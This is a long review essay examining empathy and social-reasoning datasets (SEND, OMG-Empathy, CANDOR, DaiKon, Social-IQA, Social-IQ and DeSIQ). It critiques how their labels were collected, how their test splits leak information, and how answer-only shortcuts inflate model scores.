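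Ong and colleagues call the two networks comparable to the human benchmark because the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.10). With only 39 test clips, this is weak evidence that they are equal. The VRNN's average was 0.08 below the observers', and the paper's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 below to 0.02 above. The networks were also much less consistent. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across clips, compared with 0.12 for the observers, so they scored well on some clips and very poorly on others.

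SEND usefully keeps the 10 tellers in its test set out of the training and validation sets, so the scores reflect performance on unfamiliar people, though mostly young ones (the average teller was 24). But the benchmark measures agreement among observers rather than with the tellers.

### OMG-Empathy's listeners

Barros and colleagues filmed both storytellers and listeners. Four members of their department's staff each told two stories to each of ten listeners, who weren't told that the stories were fictional. Each speaker followed a fixed sequence of events, improvised the details, and kept to an assigned manner. The "introverted" speaker talked in a monotone and avoided eye contact, while the "excited" one gesticulated and overreacted. Since each speaker told only two stories, always in the same manner, researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of a story from the effect of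 the person telling it.

The listeners attended 45-minute sessions on two days. After each session they watched the recordings and used a joystick to rate how the conversation had affected their mood, from -1 to 1. The dataset has one rating per video frame, at 25 frames per second. Barros and colleagues give its total length as both seven and eight hours. Seven is correct, since Mallol-Ragolta, Schmitt and colleagues (2019) report 422 minutes and 34 seconds of video in *Performance analysis of unimodal and multimodal models in valence-based empathy recognition*.

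The speakers didn't rate their own feelings, and because their stories were fictional, they may not have felt the emotions they described. Researchers therefore can't check whether a listener shared the speaker's emotion. Barros and colleagues acknowledge they didn't investigate what caused the changes in listeners' ratings.

### Personalised and generalised predictions

Barros and colleagues propose two ways to use the dataset. Under the personalised protocol, a model learns how a particular listener reacts and then predicts that person's ratings for new stories. Under the generalised protocol, it predicts how listeners in general will react to a new story. Their 2018 competition had a track for each.

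The two tracks use almost the same scoring, according to the rules on the University of Hamburg's *Empathy Prediction Challenge* page. The test set has three stories and ten listeners, which makes 30 curves. The personalised track averages the CCC for each listener and then across listeners, while the generalised track averages it for each story and then across stories. For the same predictions, both give the mean of the same 30 numbers, which explains why teams that entered one model in both tracks got identical scores. It also makes the generalised track stricter than its name suggests, because a model that perfectly predicted the average reaction would still lose points whenever an individual listener differed from it.

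The scores were low. The University of Hamburg's *Results 2018* page lists 0.17 for the winning entry on both tracks, 0.14 for the next two teams' best entries and 0.06 for the organisers' baseline. Barros and colleagues later published a stronger baseline, which reached 0.19 (personalised) and 0.23 (generalised) using the listener's face and voice, though they don't specify which stories these figures cover. With the speaker's face and voice instead, it reached only 0.11 and 0.13, and combining data from both people was worse than using the listener's alone. The baseline was therefore better at recognising a listener's mood from their own face and voice than at predicting how a story would affect them.

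Performance also varied widely. The winning entry, described in *Towards a Multimodal Time-Based Empathy Prediction System* (Barbieri, Guizzo and colleagues, 2019), had an average CCC of 0.34 for one listener and -0.07 for another. It did best on the story about cheating in an exam, at 0.43. On the story about winning a martial arts challenge, its ten scores average -0.02 (the paper prints 0.02). The Singapore team's model, described in *A Multimodal LSTM for Predicting Listener Empathic Responses Over Time*, also did poorly on that story. Barros and colleagues note that the story's average ratings changed relatively little, which may partly explain the low scores, since CCC tends to be low for flat curves.

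Some of the error probably comes from the labels. Barbieri and colleagues noticed that the ratings could swing between positive and negative several times within a few hundred milliseconds, and suspected the joystick was the cause. The Singapore team also describes large, sharp jumps. Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues, by contrast, considered the ratings stable enough to keep only one frame in five. If the rapid swings are noise, no model could reach a CCC of 1, but nobody has measured the highest achievable score.

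### New stories, but not new people

Barros and colleagues divided the videos by story:

| Set | Stories | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting a band, a bad flight, an adventurous journey, bad food | All four | All ten |
| Validation | A childhood friend | Introverted | All ten |
| Test | An old dog, cheating in an exam, winning a martial arts challenge | Calm, extroverted, excited | All ten |

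Every listener and speaker in the test set therefore also appears in the training data. This suits the personalised protocol, which is meant for a robot that adapts to its owner. It is a serious limitation for the generalised protocol, because a good score wouldn't show that the model works for listeners other than these ten.

The winning entry relied on this overlap, though it still scored only 0.17. Barbieri and colleagues gave parts of their system the identity of the listener on screen, then shifted and stretched its predictions to match the average and spread of that listener's training ratings. The second step directly improves the CCC. Both steps need labelled recordings of the same person, which a system wouldn't have for a new user.

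Evidence is mixed on whether training models on individual listeners improves their predictions. When the Singapore team trained its best model further on each listener's videos, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.32 on the validation story but stayed at 0.14 on the test stories. Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues got 0.11 on the test stories with personalised models and at most 0.06 with general ones, but caution that scores this low may mean their models were fitting noise. Each personalised model was trained on only four or five videos, so personalisation might still help with more data.

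### The same conversation rated from three sides

*Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) has self-reports, partner reports and observer labels for the same 500 written conversations. Pairs of online workers read a news article about something bad that had happened. Each worker wrote a short essay about it and rated their own concern and distress on the scale used for NewsEssay. The pair then discussed the article for at least 15 turns and rated each other's empathy from 1 to 7. Three other workers rated the empathy in each turn.

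| Labels compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-reported empathy and the partner's rating, for the person who started the conversation | 0.13 |
| Self-reported empathy and the partner's rating, for the other person | 0.35 |
| Observers' ratings of the turns and the partner's rating | 0.13 |
| Observers' ratings of the turns and self-reported empathy | Not significant |

Even at the highest of these correlations, one label accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Omitaomu and colleagues connect the low figures to earlier research showing that people don't know how they come across. A simpler explanation is that the labels measure different things. The self-report measures concern for the people in the article before the conversation, while the partner's rating measures how empathetic the person seemed during it. Someone can be moved by a report about a flood and still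 be curt with a stranger online. The low correlations are good evidence that these labels aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that people misjudge their own empathy.

A person's writing style predicted their partner's empathy rating better than the person's self-report did. Pronoun use had a correlation of 0.47 with the partner's rating, perhaps because people use more pronouns when they connect a story to their own lives. Extroverts reported less concern about the articles, but their partners tended to rate them as more empathetic.

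The observers also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27 for empathy, the lowest of the four things they rated, and labels this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. Omitaomu and colleagues say that filtering the ratings and calculating alpha differently would raise every value above 0.7, but they call this "alpha hacking" and don't rely on it. Only 75 workers produced the 500 conversations, and one took part in 88 of them, so a few people's habits could also affect the correlations.

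The observers' labels were the easiest to predict. One type of neural network reached a correlation of 0.58 with their ratings of single turns, but only 0.27 and 0.12 with the two partners' ratings of whole conversations. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the network had 5,821 labelled turns but only 1,000 partner ratings. The researchers also divided the turns at random, so turns from one conversation could be in both the training and test data. Still, a developer who picks the label with the best prediction score would get the observers' opinion rather than that of the person in the conversation.

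### A month with a robot at home

For EmpathicStories++, Shen and colleagues put robots running ChatGPT in people's homes for a month. Five of the 46 participants withdrew, and the other 41 completed 269 sessions, which produced 53 hours of video. In each session, the participant told the robot a personal story. The robot replied and retrieved three stories by other people that its software matched to the participant's own. The participant read them on a tablet and rated how much empathy they felt towards each, from 1 to 5. They then talked about one of the stories, including how they related to the narrator and how they might comfort that person.

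The ratings averaged 3.3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so participants were willing to report feeling little empathy for a story. But the software chose stories that each participant was likely to empathise with, so the data contain little about how people respond to experiences very unlike their own.

Shen and colleagues tested whether models could predict the ratings from the participant's own story or from their later reflections. The table shows two text-only models, GPT-4 and EmpathicStoriesBART, and AMER, a network that used both audio and text in this test. Shen's group had previously trained EmpathicStoriesBART on similar stories. Accuracy and F1 are for a simpler version of the task, in which models predicted only whether a rating was high or low.

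| Model | Own story: correlation | Own story: accuracy | Reflections: correlation | Reflections: accuracy | Reflections: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 83% | 0.51 | 74% | 0.75 |
| EmpathicStoriesBART | About 0 | 81% | 0.33 | 74% | 0.76 |
| AMER | 0.07 | 54% | 0.37 | 69% | 0.67 |
| "Majority voting" | | | | 75% | 0.84 |

Predictions from the reflections were better, not surprisingly, because people who have just read a story often say outright whether they related to it. Predicting their reaction from their own story is much harder, because the model has to judge how a person's experience will affect their response to someone else's. GPT-4's 83% accuracy makes that task look easier than it is. EmpathicStoriesBART reached 81% with a correlation of about zero, which suggests most cases fell into one category.

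The last row of the table raises a similar problem for the reflections. Shen and colleagues report a result from "majority voting based on the label distribution", a method they don't explain, that beats every model on both accuracy and F1. If three quarters of the ratings counted as high, a program that always answered "high" would come very close to that result, with an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86. If that is what majority voting means here, none of the models beat a constant answer on either measure, and GPT-4's correlation of 0.51 is the better evidence that a model learned something from the reflections.

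An LSTM that used video and text had the highest correlation in the paper, 0.56. This result deserves little weight, since the same model had an accuracy of only 57% and its correlations were between 0.02 and 0.07 when it used other combinations of inputs.

The way the researchers divided the data may also have inflated some scores. They cut the recordings into eight-second clips that start one second apart, so neighbouring clips share seven seconds. This produced 99,357 clips of people telling their stories and 84,705 of people reflecting, but there can be at most 807 ratings, three for each session. The main text doesn't report whether all of a participant's clips went into the same set. If the researchers divided the clips at random, they could have tested a network on clips almost identical to those it had learned from. That could inflate the trained networks' scores, but not those of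 GPT-4, which worked from a prompt. The networks were around 50% accurate on participants' own stories, so any such overlap probably didn't help much there, but it could have helped more with the reflections.

### Memory, self-image and access

The main objection to self-reports is that people remember their feelings imperfectly and like to think well of themselves. Both could affect these datasets. SEND's tellers filled in questionnaires before they rated their videos, and an OMG-Empathy listener might hear three more stories before rating the first. Someone who remembers a story as sad may rate its cheerful beginning too low. Watching the recording helps people remember, but it may also lead them to judge themselves as an observer would, as El-Tawil and colleagues suggest about IEMOCAP's actors.

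Self-image probably distorts ratings of empathy more than ratings of mood. Few people want to admit that they felt nothing for a disaster victim, but a slightly unpleasant mood is less embarrassing to report. None of the four papers measures either bias. Asking people to rate the same recording again a week later would at least show how stable their answers are.

The usual argument for self-ratings is that no outsider has better access to a feeling than the person who has it. Shen and colleagues make this argument for empathy, which they call an inherently subjective process. The argument is partly convincing, since observers see only what people show. When self-ratings and outside annotations disagree, the disagreement alone is not evidence of which is wrong. In the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, each outside annotator agreed with the participants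 about equally poorly, and the standard deviation of their Krippendorff's alphas was only 0.03. One careless annotator is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result would look the same whether the participants misreported their feelings or the annotators misread them.

People can misreport their own feelings, as the jumps in OMG-Empathy's joystick ratings suggest. They also have direct access only to their own feelings, not to anyone else's. Self-reports are therefore the best available label for emotional empathy, but the person who received a reply needs to rate the empathy it expressed, including when the reply came from a chatbot.

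SEND already has both sets of labels needed to test empathic accuracy, since tellers rated their own feelings from moment to moment and observers guessed those feelings at the same moments. Researchers could score a model against the tellers' ratings and use the observers' accuracy as the human benchmark. This would also show whether a model trained on observers' ratings can detect anything the observers missed.

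## Recorded natural conversation between people

*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,656 video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated the call and each other. Both people talk, listen and react to each other, as in ordinary conversation, whereas SEND's storytellers spoke to a camera in an empty room and OMG-Empathy's speakers followed a plan. The ratings come from the participants themselves, but each one covers about half an hour of talk.

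### Video calls between strangers

Reece's team recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, between January and November 2020. About 15,000 people completed a first survey. Software then paired people who were free at the same time, without considering age, gender or other demographics. Those who finished the study earned $15. Over 3,000 people reported at least one partner who never turned up. The team removed about 300 recordings, mainly because of technical faults or because someone who hadn't consented appeared on camera.

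The final dataset has 1,456 participants aged 19 to 66. More than half of them had several conversations, so researchers who want to test a model on people it wasn't trained on need to split the data by person rather than by call.

Participants could talk about anything, as if they had just met at a social event, for at least 25 minutes. The average call lasted 31 minutes. They rated their mood before and after the call. Afterwards, they also answered questions about how much they enjoyed the call, how much they liked their partner, and how intelligent the partner seemed. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (Withanage, Redcay and Espy-Wilson, 2026) reports that the full set of questions has 229 items. Reece and colleagues used software to produce transcripts and to measure pauses, overlaps, pitch, loudness, nods and facial expressions.

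### Turn-taking

The median interval between one person finishing and the other starting was 80 milliseconds. About 52% of speaker changes had a silent gap, with a median of 380 milliseconds, and in the other 48% the speakers overlapped. People can't plan a reply in 80 milliseconds, so they must predict when the speaker will finish. A voice assistant that waits for a full second of silence responds much more slowly than a person does.

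Listeners also used about 1,000 backchannel words an hour. These are short signals, such as "mhm", that show someone is listening without taking over the conversation. "Yeah" accounted for nearly 40% of them.

People enjoyed the call less when their partner answered slowly. Among speakers who left a gap on average, each extra second was associated with a drop of about one point in their partner's enjoyment on a nine-point scale. Most gaps are well under a second, so enjoyment differs by much less than a point between the partners of two typical speakers. People may also answer slowly because a conversation is already going badly.

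Results can depend on how a program defines a turn. One program started a new turn whenever the other person made a sound, which gave an average turn of 2.2 seconds. Another started a new turn only after the speaker's sentence ended, which gave an average of 8.5 seconds. The estimated link between longer turns and enjoyment was almost the same with both definitions (0.07 and 0.06). Reece and colleagues found it significant only with the second and present this as evidence that the definition matters, but the first estimate was just less precise.

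### Mood and good conversationalists

Participants' average mood rating rose from 6.12 before the call to 7.32 after it, and it rose in every age group. Reece and colleagues think the conversation was the main cause, which is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of people who didn't have one. The participants had also volunteered to talk to a stranger, and people who dread doing so might feel differently.

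To find out what makes a good conversationalist, the team asked participants to rate their partner from 0 to 100 against the last 100 people they had talked to. The average rating was 73. The table compares people rated in the top quarter with those in the bottom quarter.

| Behaviour | People in the top quarter, compared with the bottom quarter |
|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 0.1 words per second faster (the overall average was 3.3) |
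| Nodding while listening | 4 percentage points more often |
| Shaking the head while listening | 3 percentage points more often |
| Happy expression while listening | 3.5 percentage points higher estimated probability |
| Intensity of the voice | 1.3 percentage points higher estimated probability of high intensity |
| Loudness | Same average, but more quiet turns and more loud ones |

These differences are too small to identify a good conversationalist from any one behaviour. But good listeners also shook their heads more, which suggests that they react to what they hear rather than nodding at everything.

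Some of CANDOR's automated measurements are rough. The nod detector missed many nods, and the model that rated vocal intensity was trained on recordings of actors reading simple sentences. The facial-expression software detected almost no sadness, fear or disgust, so the team analysed only happiness. CANDOR may contain little visible distress, or the software may have missed it.

### Related measures without an empathy label

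CANDOR has no moment-by-moment empathy labels. Participants gave their opinions only after the call, and stopping them after every reply would have disrupted the conversation. One member of the team watched all 850 hours, but that person's notes describe whole conversations, such as those with unusually strong rapport.

Liking is the easiest related quality to study, because each person rated how much they liked their partner and how much they thought the partner liked them. Comparing one person's guess with the other's rating gives a simple test of cognitive empathy. Earlier research found that people tend to underestimate how much a new acquaintance likes them. *Gendered language and liking* (Banu and Vogel, 2026) uses CANDOR to look for expressions associated with this "liking gap". *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (2024) asked language models to predict both kinds of rating.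 It gave them only the first 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of transcripts that averaged 11,000, although people gave their ratings after the whole call.

Feeling understood is harder to study. Withanage and colleagues combined 11 survey items into a score for how successful a conversation felt. The items cover mood, enjoyment, liking and the partner's skill as a conversationalist, but not whether the person felt understood. Participants' written comments and questions about common ground come closer to measuring this. For example, *Time is On My Side* (2025) quotes someone who praised their partner for asking good questions and leaving space for the answers.

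The recordings are also useful for teaching a system when to speak. The system in *RESPOND* (2026) chooses between taking the turn, giving a backchannel and staying silent. Its F1 score for taking the turn was 0.85 on CANDOR.

Withanage and colleagues compared facial reactions in the 91 calls with the highest success scores and the 35 with the lowest. Partners' smile-related movements rose and fell together slightly more in the successful calls, but this difference could easily be chance. The researchers tested 17 facial movements, and after correction for the number of tests, even the three strongest results had adjusted p-values of 0.33 or more. They nonetheless call the smile result a robust sign of success. They have stronger evidence that the least successful calls had far fewer turns.

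### Turning ratings into a test for a model

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) used a success score of this kind to test model judges, which are language models that score conversations. It paired each of the 91 most successful calls with each of the 35 least successful, giving 3,185 pairs. A judge got a pair right if it preferred the call that the participants had rated higher. The judges were also tested on 1,000 general pairs, whose scores differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

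| Method | Most against least successful calls | General pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always choosing the longer transcript | 83% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scoring each transcript separately | 94% | 66% |

The 94% accuracy is less impressive because a program that only compares call lengths gets 83%. People who enjoy a call tend to keep talking, so length can indicate that a call went well without showing what either person did to make it go well. The 3,185 pairs also reuse the same 35 unsuccessful calls, so they provide less evidence than 3,185 independent pairs would. Across all the calls, no judge's scores correlated above 0.32 with the participants' ratings.

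A judge that relies on length could do badly elsewhere. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Picking the shorter of two calls matched raters' opinions of which agent had done the task better 65% of the time. No model judge matched the raters more often than that, while human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time.

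### One rating for 160 replies

The average CANDOR call has about 320 turns, so one person's rating of a call covers about 160 replies by their partner. This makes it hard for developers to use the ratings to teach a chatbot which individual replies are good.

Suppose a developer labels every reply in a highly rated call "good" and every reply in a poorly rated call "bad". Here is an invented example with 50 replies in each call:

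| Call | Label given to every reply | Replies that were attentive | Replies that were dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly rated | Good | 48 | 2 |
| Poorly rated | Bad | 30 | 20 |

Only 68 of the 100 labels are correct, those for the 48 attentive replies in the first call and the 20 dismissive replies in the second. A judge that correctly classified every reply as attentive or dismissive would therefore score 68% on this test, while one that ignored the replies and told the two calls apart by their background noise would score 100%.

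With enough calls, a model could still learn that attentive replies are more common in highly rated ones. But this correlation wouldn't show whether attentive replies make a call enjoyable or people are more attentive to partners they enjoy. Ratings also depend on the topic, the person's mood beforehand and how generously they rate everyone. CANDOR's mood ratings and repeat participants help researchers adjust for mood and generosity, but they don't show which reply affected the rating.

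*Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* (O'Nell, Sanchez and Finn, 2026) measured how close in meaning each turn in CANDOR calls was to the one before. In most calls, this closeness rose and fell over both short and long stretches, a pattern called pink noise. The pattern was stronger in calls that people enjoyed and wanted to continue, and it weakened when the researchers shuffled the turns. It spans many turns, so a system that scores replies one at a time can't detect it.

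### DaiKon's automatic labels

Two newer collections have labels for shorter stretches of conversation. *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird et al., 2026) describes 945 conversations collected by Hume AI, a company that develops models of emotional expression. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) describes a much larger collection from Meta.

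| Dataset | Hours | Who talked | What a label covers | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR | 850 | Strangers on video calls | The whole call or the partner | Both participants |
| DaiKon | 743 | Pairs on an online platform | A stretch of speech or a 30-second window | Software |
| Seamless Interaction | 4,065 | Strangers, friends, relatives, colleagues and actors, mostly in the same room | A moment lasting a few seconds, in a small part of the data | Some participants, and trained observers |

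DaiKon's participants talked for as long as they liked, with prompts such as a question about their last holiday. About half of the conversations are in English, and most of the others are in Spanish, Polish, Dutch or German. The challenge's three tasks were to predict the intensity of ten emotions in each stretch of speech, who would speak next and when, and how much rapport the pair had in each 30-second window.

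Models, rather than participants or human annotators, produced the emotion and rapport labels. The emotion labels came from Hume's speech model. The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored rapport from 0 to 1, based on the transcript and a summary of how each person sounded. Tzirakis and colleagues explain that human ratings would be expensive at this scale, but they don't report checking the rapport scores against any human ratings. A high score on the rapport task therefore shows that a system's predictions match Qwen's scores, which may differ from the participants' own judgments.

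The organisers' audio system reached a CCC of 0.68 for rapport, against 0.26 for video. Qwen had no information about faces when it assigned the labels, so this gap doesn't show that voices reveal more about rapport than faces do.

The emotion task is meant to study how one person influences another, but the organisers' system had access to the speech whose emotion it had to predict. The system could therefore have reached its CCC of 0.40 by recognising emotion in the speaker's voice, without learning anything about the partner's influence.

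Access to the challenge data is much more restricted than access to CANDOR, whose recordings and surveys are available to researchers who register. Under the rules on the challenge's web page, *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge*, teams had to state their research goals and sign a licence agreement, and could use the data only for the challenge. Submissions closed in May 2026.

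### Meta's Seamless Interaction

Agrawal and colleagues recorded 4,284 people in ten US cities between June 2024 and May 2025, mainly to build avatars that move and react naturally. Pairs met for sessions of about an hour, divided into conversations and activities of two to ten minutes. The "naturalistic" part has 2,745 hours of people without acting training. About half of it is of pairs who already knew each other; CANDOR has no such pairs. In one prompt, a participant describes a time when someone criticised them unfairly, and the partner discusses it with them.

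The other 1,320 hours are improvised, mostly by pairs of professional actors. They cover behaviour, such as bullying, that is rare or would be unethical to provoke in a laboratory. Like other acted dialogue, these scenes show how people act out such behaviour. Even the naturalistic conversations are less free than those in CANDOR, because a moderator was present and steered people away from violence, discrimination and overt political debate.

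The most useful labels for studying empathy cover only 4.7 hours, about 0.1% of the dataset. Trained observers described what a person seemed to be thinking or feeling, and why, in about 5,100 short moments. For 751 moments, the participants themselves described what they had been thinking or feeling. Where both descriptions exist, researchers can check whether an observer or a model understood what the person was feeling at that moment, which CANDOR's surveys don't allow.

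Annotators chose moments when someone looked or sounded noticeably different from usual, and participants described only those they remembered, so this test leaves out feelings that didn't show or were forgotten. If Omar's mood sank as he listened to Ines but his face and voice stayed the same, annotators would not have chosen that moment.

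## Multiple-choice tests of social reasoning

Multiple-choice tests of social intelligence check more directly whether someone understood a particular moment in a conversation, which a rating of a half-hour call can't show. They are also easy to score because each question has an answer key.

Social-IQA uses short written situations, while the similarly named Social-IQ uses online videos. Both need convincing wrong answers. If the wrong answers are sillier or gloomier than the right ones, a model can choose correctly without understanding the situation or even reading the question.

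### How workers wrote Social-IQA

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) found situations to ask about in ATOMIC, a database of commonsense knowledge about 24,000 short events. ATOMIC lists likely causes and effects of each event under nine headings. Six concern the person who acts, such as their intentions and reactions, and three concern other people (*Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, 2022).

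Online workers first turned an ATOMIC event, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", into a sentence about a named person, such as Alex. Workers then added detail, such as that the food made a huge mess, and received a question based on one of the headings, such as "What will Alex want to do next?" They could edit the question and wrote two right answers, such as "mop up". Questions about what someone will want make up 29% of the dataset, those about reactions 21% and those about motives 12%.

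The same workers also wrote two wrong answers, which had to resemble the right ones in topic, length and style. But people writing deliberately wrong answers tend to leave traces, such as more negative wording. Sap and colleagues therefore collected other wrong answers through what they call question-switching. They showed workers the same situation with a different question, such as "What did Alex need to do before this?", and asked for right answers to it. "Get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to this question but a wrong answer to the original question of what Alex will want to do next. The question-switched answers were much closer in tone to the right answers than the deliberately wrong ones were.

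Each question has one right answer and two wrong ones. Three workers checked every training question, and five more checked the validation and test questions. The team dropped any question without a majority answer. It also used a program that judged style to remove easy questions from the validation and test sets. This left 37,588 questions, 33,410 of them for training.

### Social-IQA scores and faulty questions

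The best model in the original paper was BERT-large. The table shows its accuracy on the validation set with different parts of each question removed.

| Who answered | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Situation, question and answers | 87% |
| BERT-large | Situation, question and answers | 66% |
| BERT-large | Question and answers | 53% |
| BERT-large | Situation and answers | 52% |
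| BERT-large | Answers only | 46% |
| Random guessing | | 33% |

An answer-only baseline is a model that sees only the answer options. It should do no better than chance, because nobody can know what Alex will want without knowing who Alex is or what happened. Given only the answers, BERT-large scored 12 percentage points above chance, so question-switching and filtering had not removed every clue. It scored another 20 points higher when it was also given the situation and question, so much of its score depended on them.

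BERT-large often chose an answer that suited the wrong person or the wrong time. For example, when Alex beat Aubrey at arm wrestling, it chose a feeling that suited Aubrey instead of Alex, a mistake that could lead a chatbot to console someone who had won.

On the Social-IQA test set, people scored 84% and BERT-large 64.5%. That gap is a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than BERT-large. A high score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2019 and a model may have seen them during training. Some of the questions are also faulty. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) used five language models, from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1, to audit Social-IQA and two other tests of social reasoning. They found duplicate questions, ambiguous wording and implausible answers, as well as scoring methods that put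 too much weight on the form of a model's output.

One example in the original paper is ambiguous. Robin plays a hero who fights a villain to the death in a school play, and the question is how others would feel afterwards. The answer marked correct is "hopeful that Robin will succeed", but by then the fight is presumably over. Someone in the audience could reasonably feel "sorry for the villain", which is marked wrong.

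Faults like this limit what a score near 100% could mean. People disagreed with the answer key on about one test question in six. As with IEMOCAP, a model that almost always agreed with it might only have learned the annotators' habits, or it might have memorised the questions.

### Questions about videos

For *Social-IQ*, Zadeh, Chan and colleagues (2019) collected 1,250 YouTube videos of people interacting. Over 14 months, fifty trained students wrote six questions about roughly one minute of each video, with four right answers and three wrong ones per question. Including several right answers is sensible because more than one explanation of someone's behaviour can be correct.

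About 34% of the questions start with "why" and 26% with "how". The rules excluded questions about objects or simple actions, such as "Is the man lifting weights?", but allowed a question about why a woman pretends not to hear someone. Answers average about ten words, which is long enough to give a reason as well as a feeling.

The downloadable part of the dataset has 1,015 videos and 6,090 questions. Researchers mainly use it in two formats. In the two-way format, a model chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, or judges whether a single answer is right. In the four-way format, it chooses the right answer from four options.

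Zadeh and colleagues report that people scored 95% in the two-way format and the best model scored 65%. To check whether the text gave away the answers, they also tested a model that saw only the questions and answers. It scored 57% in the two-way format and 29% in the four-way format, against chance levels of 50% and 25%. They concluded that the dataset had minimal bias.

Social-IQ 2.0, released for a competition in 2023, has 1,132 videos and 7,102 questions, nearly all of them new. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. CMU MultiComp Lab's competition page, *Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023), describes three kinds of one-minute clip: general YouTube videos, film scenes and conversations in cars. Researchers download the clips from YouTube themselves, so the dataset shrinks as people take videos down. By 2025, one group could obtain only 934 videos.

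### Sentiment as a clue

In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) tested how much a model relies on each kind of input. After training a model, they shuffled one input, such as the video, across the test examples, so that each question and answer came with another example's video. They then measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means the model was using that input.

A reproduction of the original Social-IQ model, which classified single answers as right or wrong, scored 64.84%. Four of every seven answers are right, so labeling every answer "right" scores 57%. Shuffling the videos lowered the model's score to 63.8% and shuffling the questions lowered it to 64.3%, so the model made almost no use of either. Shuffling the answers lowered it to 56.7%, slightly worse than labeling every answer "right".

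Gat and colleagues then trained a model on the answers alone. It scored 68.65%, almost four points more than the original model and also more than their own improved model (67.4%), both of which used all the inputs.

Much of the clue came from tone, because right answers tended to be positive, such as "The boy feels excited", and wrong ones negative, such as "They feel uncomfortable around each other." A sentiment program, which classifies text as positive or negative, scored 66.7% on Social-IQ without any training on it. A chatbot that relied on this clue would be biased toward judging people as happy, which is a problem when someone needs support.

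### A perfect score without the questions

*DeSIQ* (Guo, Li and Haffari, 2023) repeated the answer-only test with T5-small, a small language model. In the four-way format, where guessing would give 25%, T5-small scored 100% on Social-IQ and 63% on Social-IQ 2.0. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored only 35% on Social-IQ. Zadeh and colleagues had also used an LSTM, which probably explains why they missed the problem. An answer-only baseline near chance therefore doesn't rule out clues that another model could find.

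Guo and colleagues then swapped answers between test questions to learn what T5-small was relying on, still giving the model only the four options. The table shows how often it chose the option in the right answer's place.

| Change to the test questions | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 63% |
| Wrong answers replaced with wrong answers to other questions | 100% | 60% |
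| Right answer replaced with the right answer to another question | 100% | 62% |
| Wrong answers replaced with right answers to other questions | 25% | 25% |
| Right answer replaced with a wrong answer to another question | 24% | 24% |

T5-small did well whenever one option had been written as a right answer and the other three as wrong answers, regardless of which questions the options came from. When all four had been written as right answers, or all four as wrong ones, it did no better than chance. It had learned to detect differences in how right and wrong answers were written, which had nothing to do with the people in the videos.

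The swaps don't show what the difference was. Sentiment can't explain a perfect score, since it gave only about 67% in the easier format that Gat and colleagues used. Guo and colleagues didn't have the original videos and transcripts, so they worked from preprocessed files, and the preprocessing may have added a clue. That is only a guess, but 100% is hard to explain by wording alone. The 63% on version 2.0 is a more believable estimate of how much the wording can give away.

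### The repair and a new shortcut

The repaired dataset is also called DeSIQ. Guo and colleagues replaced every wrong answer with a right answer to another question, so that every option had been written as a right answer. This resembles the question-switching in Social-IQA. The replacements came from other videos in one version and from the same video in a harder version.

They then trained T5-small again. The last column of the table shows a modified version of the model, which processes the question and answers together instead of separately.

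| Dataset and source of the new wrong answers | Answers only, before repair | Answers only, after repair | Question and answers, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ, other videos | 100% | 34% | 62% |
| Social-IQ, same video | 100% | 34% | 62% |
| Social-IQ 2.0, other videos | 63% | 28% | 57% |

The repair removed most of the original clue, but it made another shortcut easier because a right answer to one question often makes no sense as an answer to another. If the question is "Why is the woman upset?", a model can reject "Yes, they are good friends" without watching the video. A model can therefore score around 60% on DeSIQ without any evidence from the video.

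On the repaired version 2.0, adding the sound raised accuracy from 57% to 74%, which suggests that the recordings contain useful information. But adding the transcript, video and sound together lowered accuracy to 38%. Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the differences between these combinations are weak evidence of which input matters most.

### What people could answer from the video or the transcript

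Questions about a video should require watching it. *Leveraging LLMs with Iterative Loop Structure for Enhanced Social Intelligence* (Mori, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many do, using 1,297 questions about 200 Social-IQ 2.0 videos. Two groups of three people answered the questions. One group watched the videos, apparently with sound, and the other read only the transcripts. Both could mark a question as unanswerable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the same questions using the transcript and ten still images from each video. If it marked a question as unanswerable, it could get a description of one more image and try again.

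| Who answered | Evidence | Right | Wrong | "Unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| People | Transcript | 38% | 11% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript and images | 72% | 26% | 2% |

People thought they could answer only about half the questions from the transcript, so many questions do depend on something they would have to see or hear. If they had guessed at random instead of declining to answer, they would have been right only about 50% of the time. T5-small scored 63% on Social-IQ 2.0 without the transcript or the question. The two tests used different samples of questions, but the comparison shows how misleading a model's score can be. T5-small outscored people who had read the whole conversation because it had trained on thousands of the dataset's answers.

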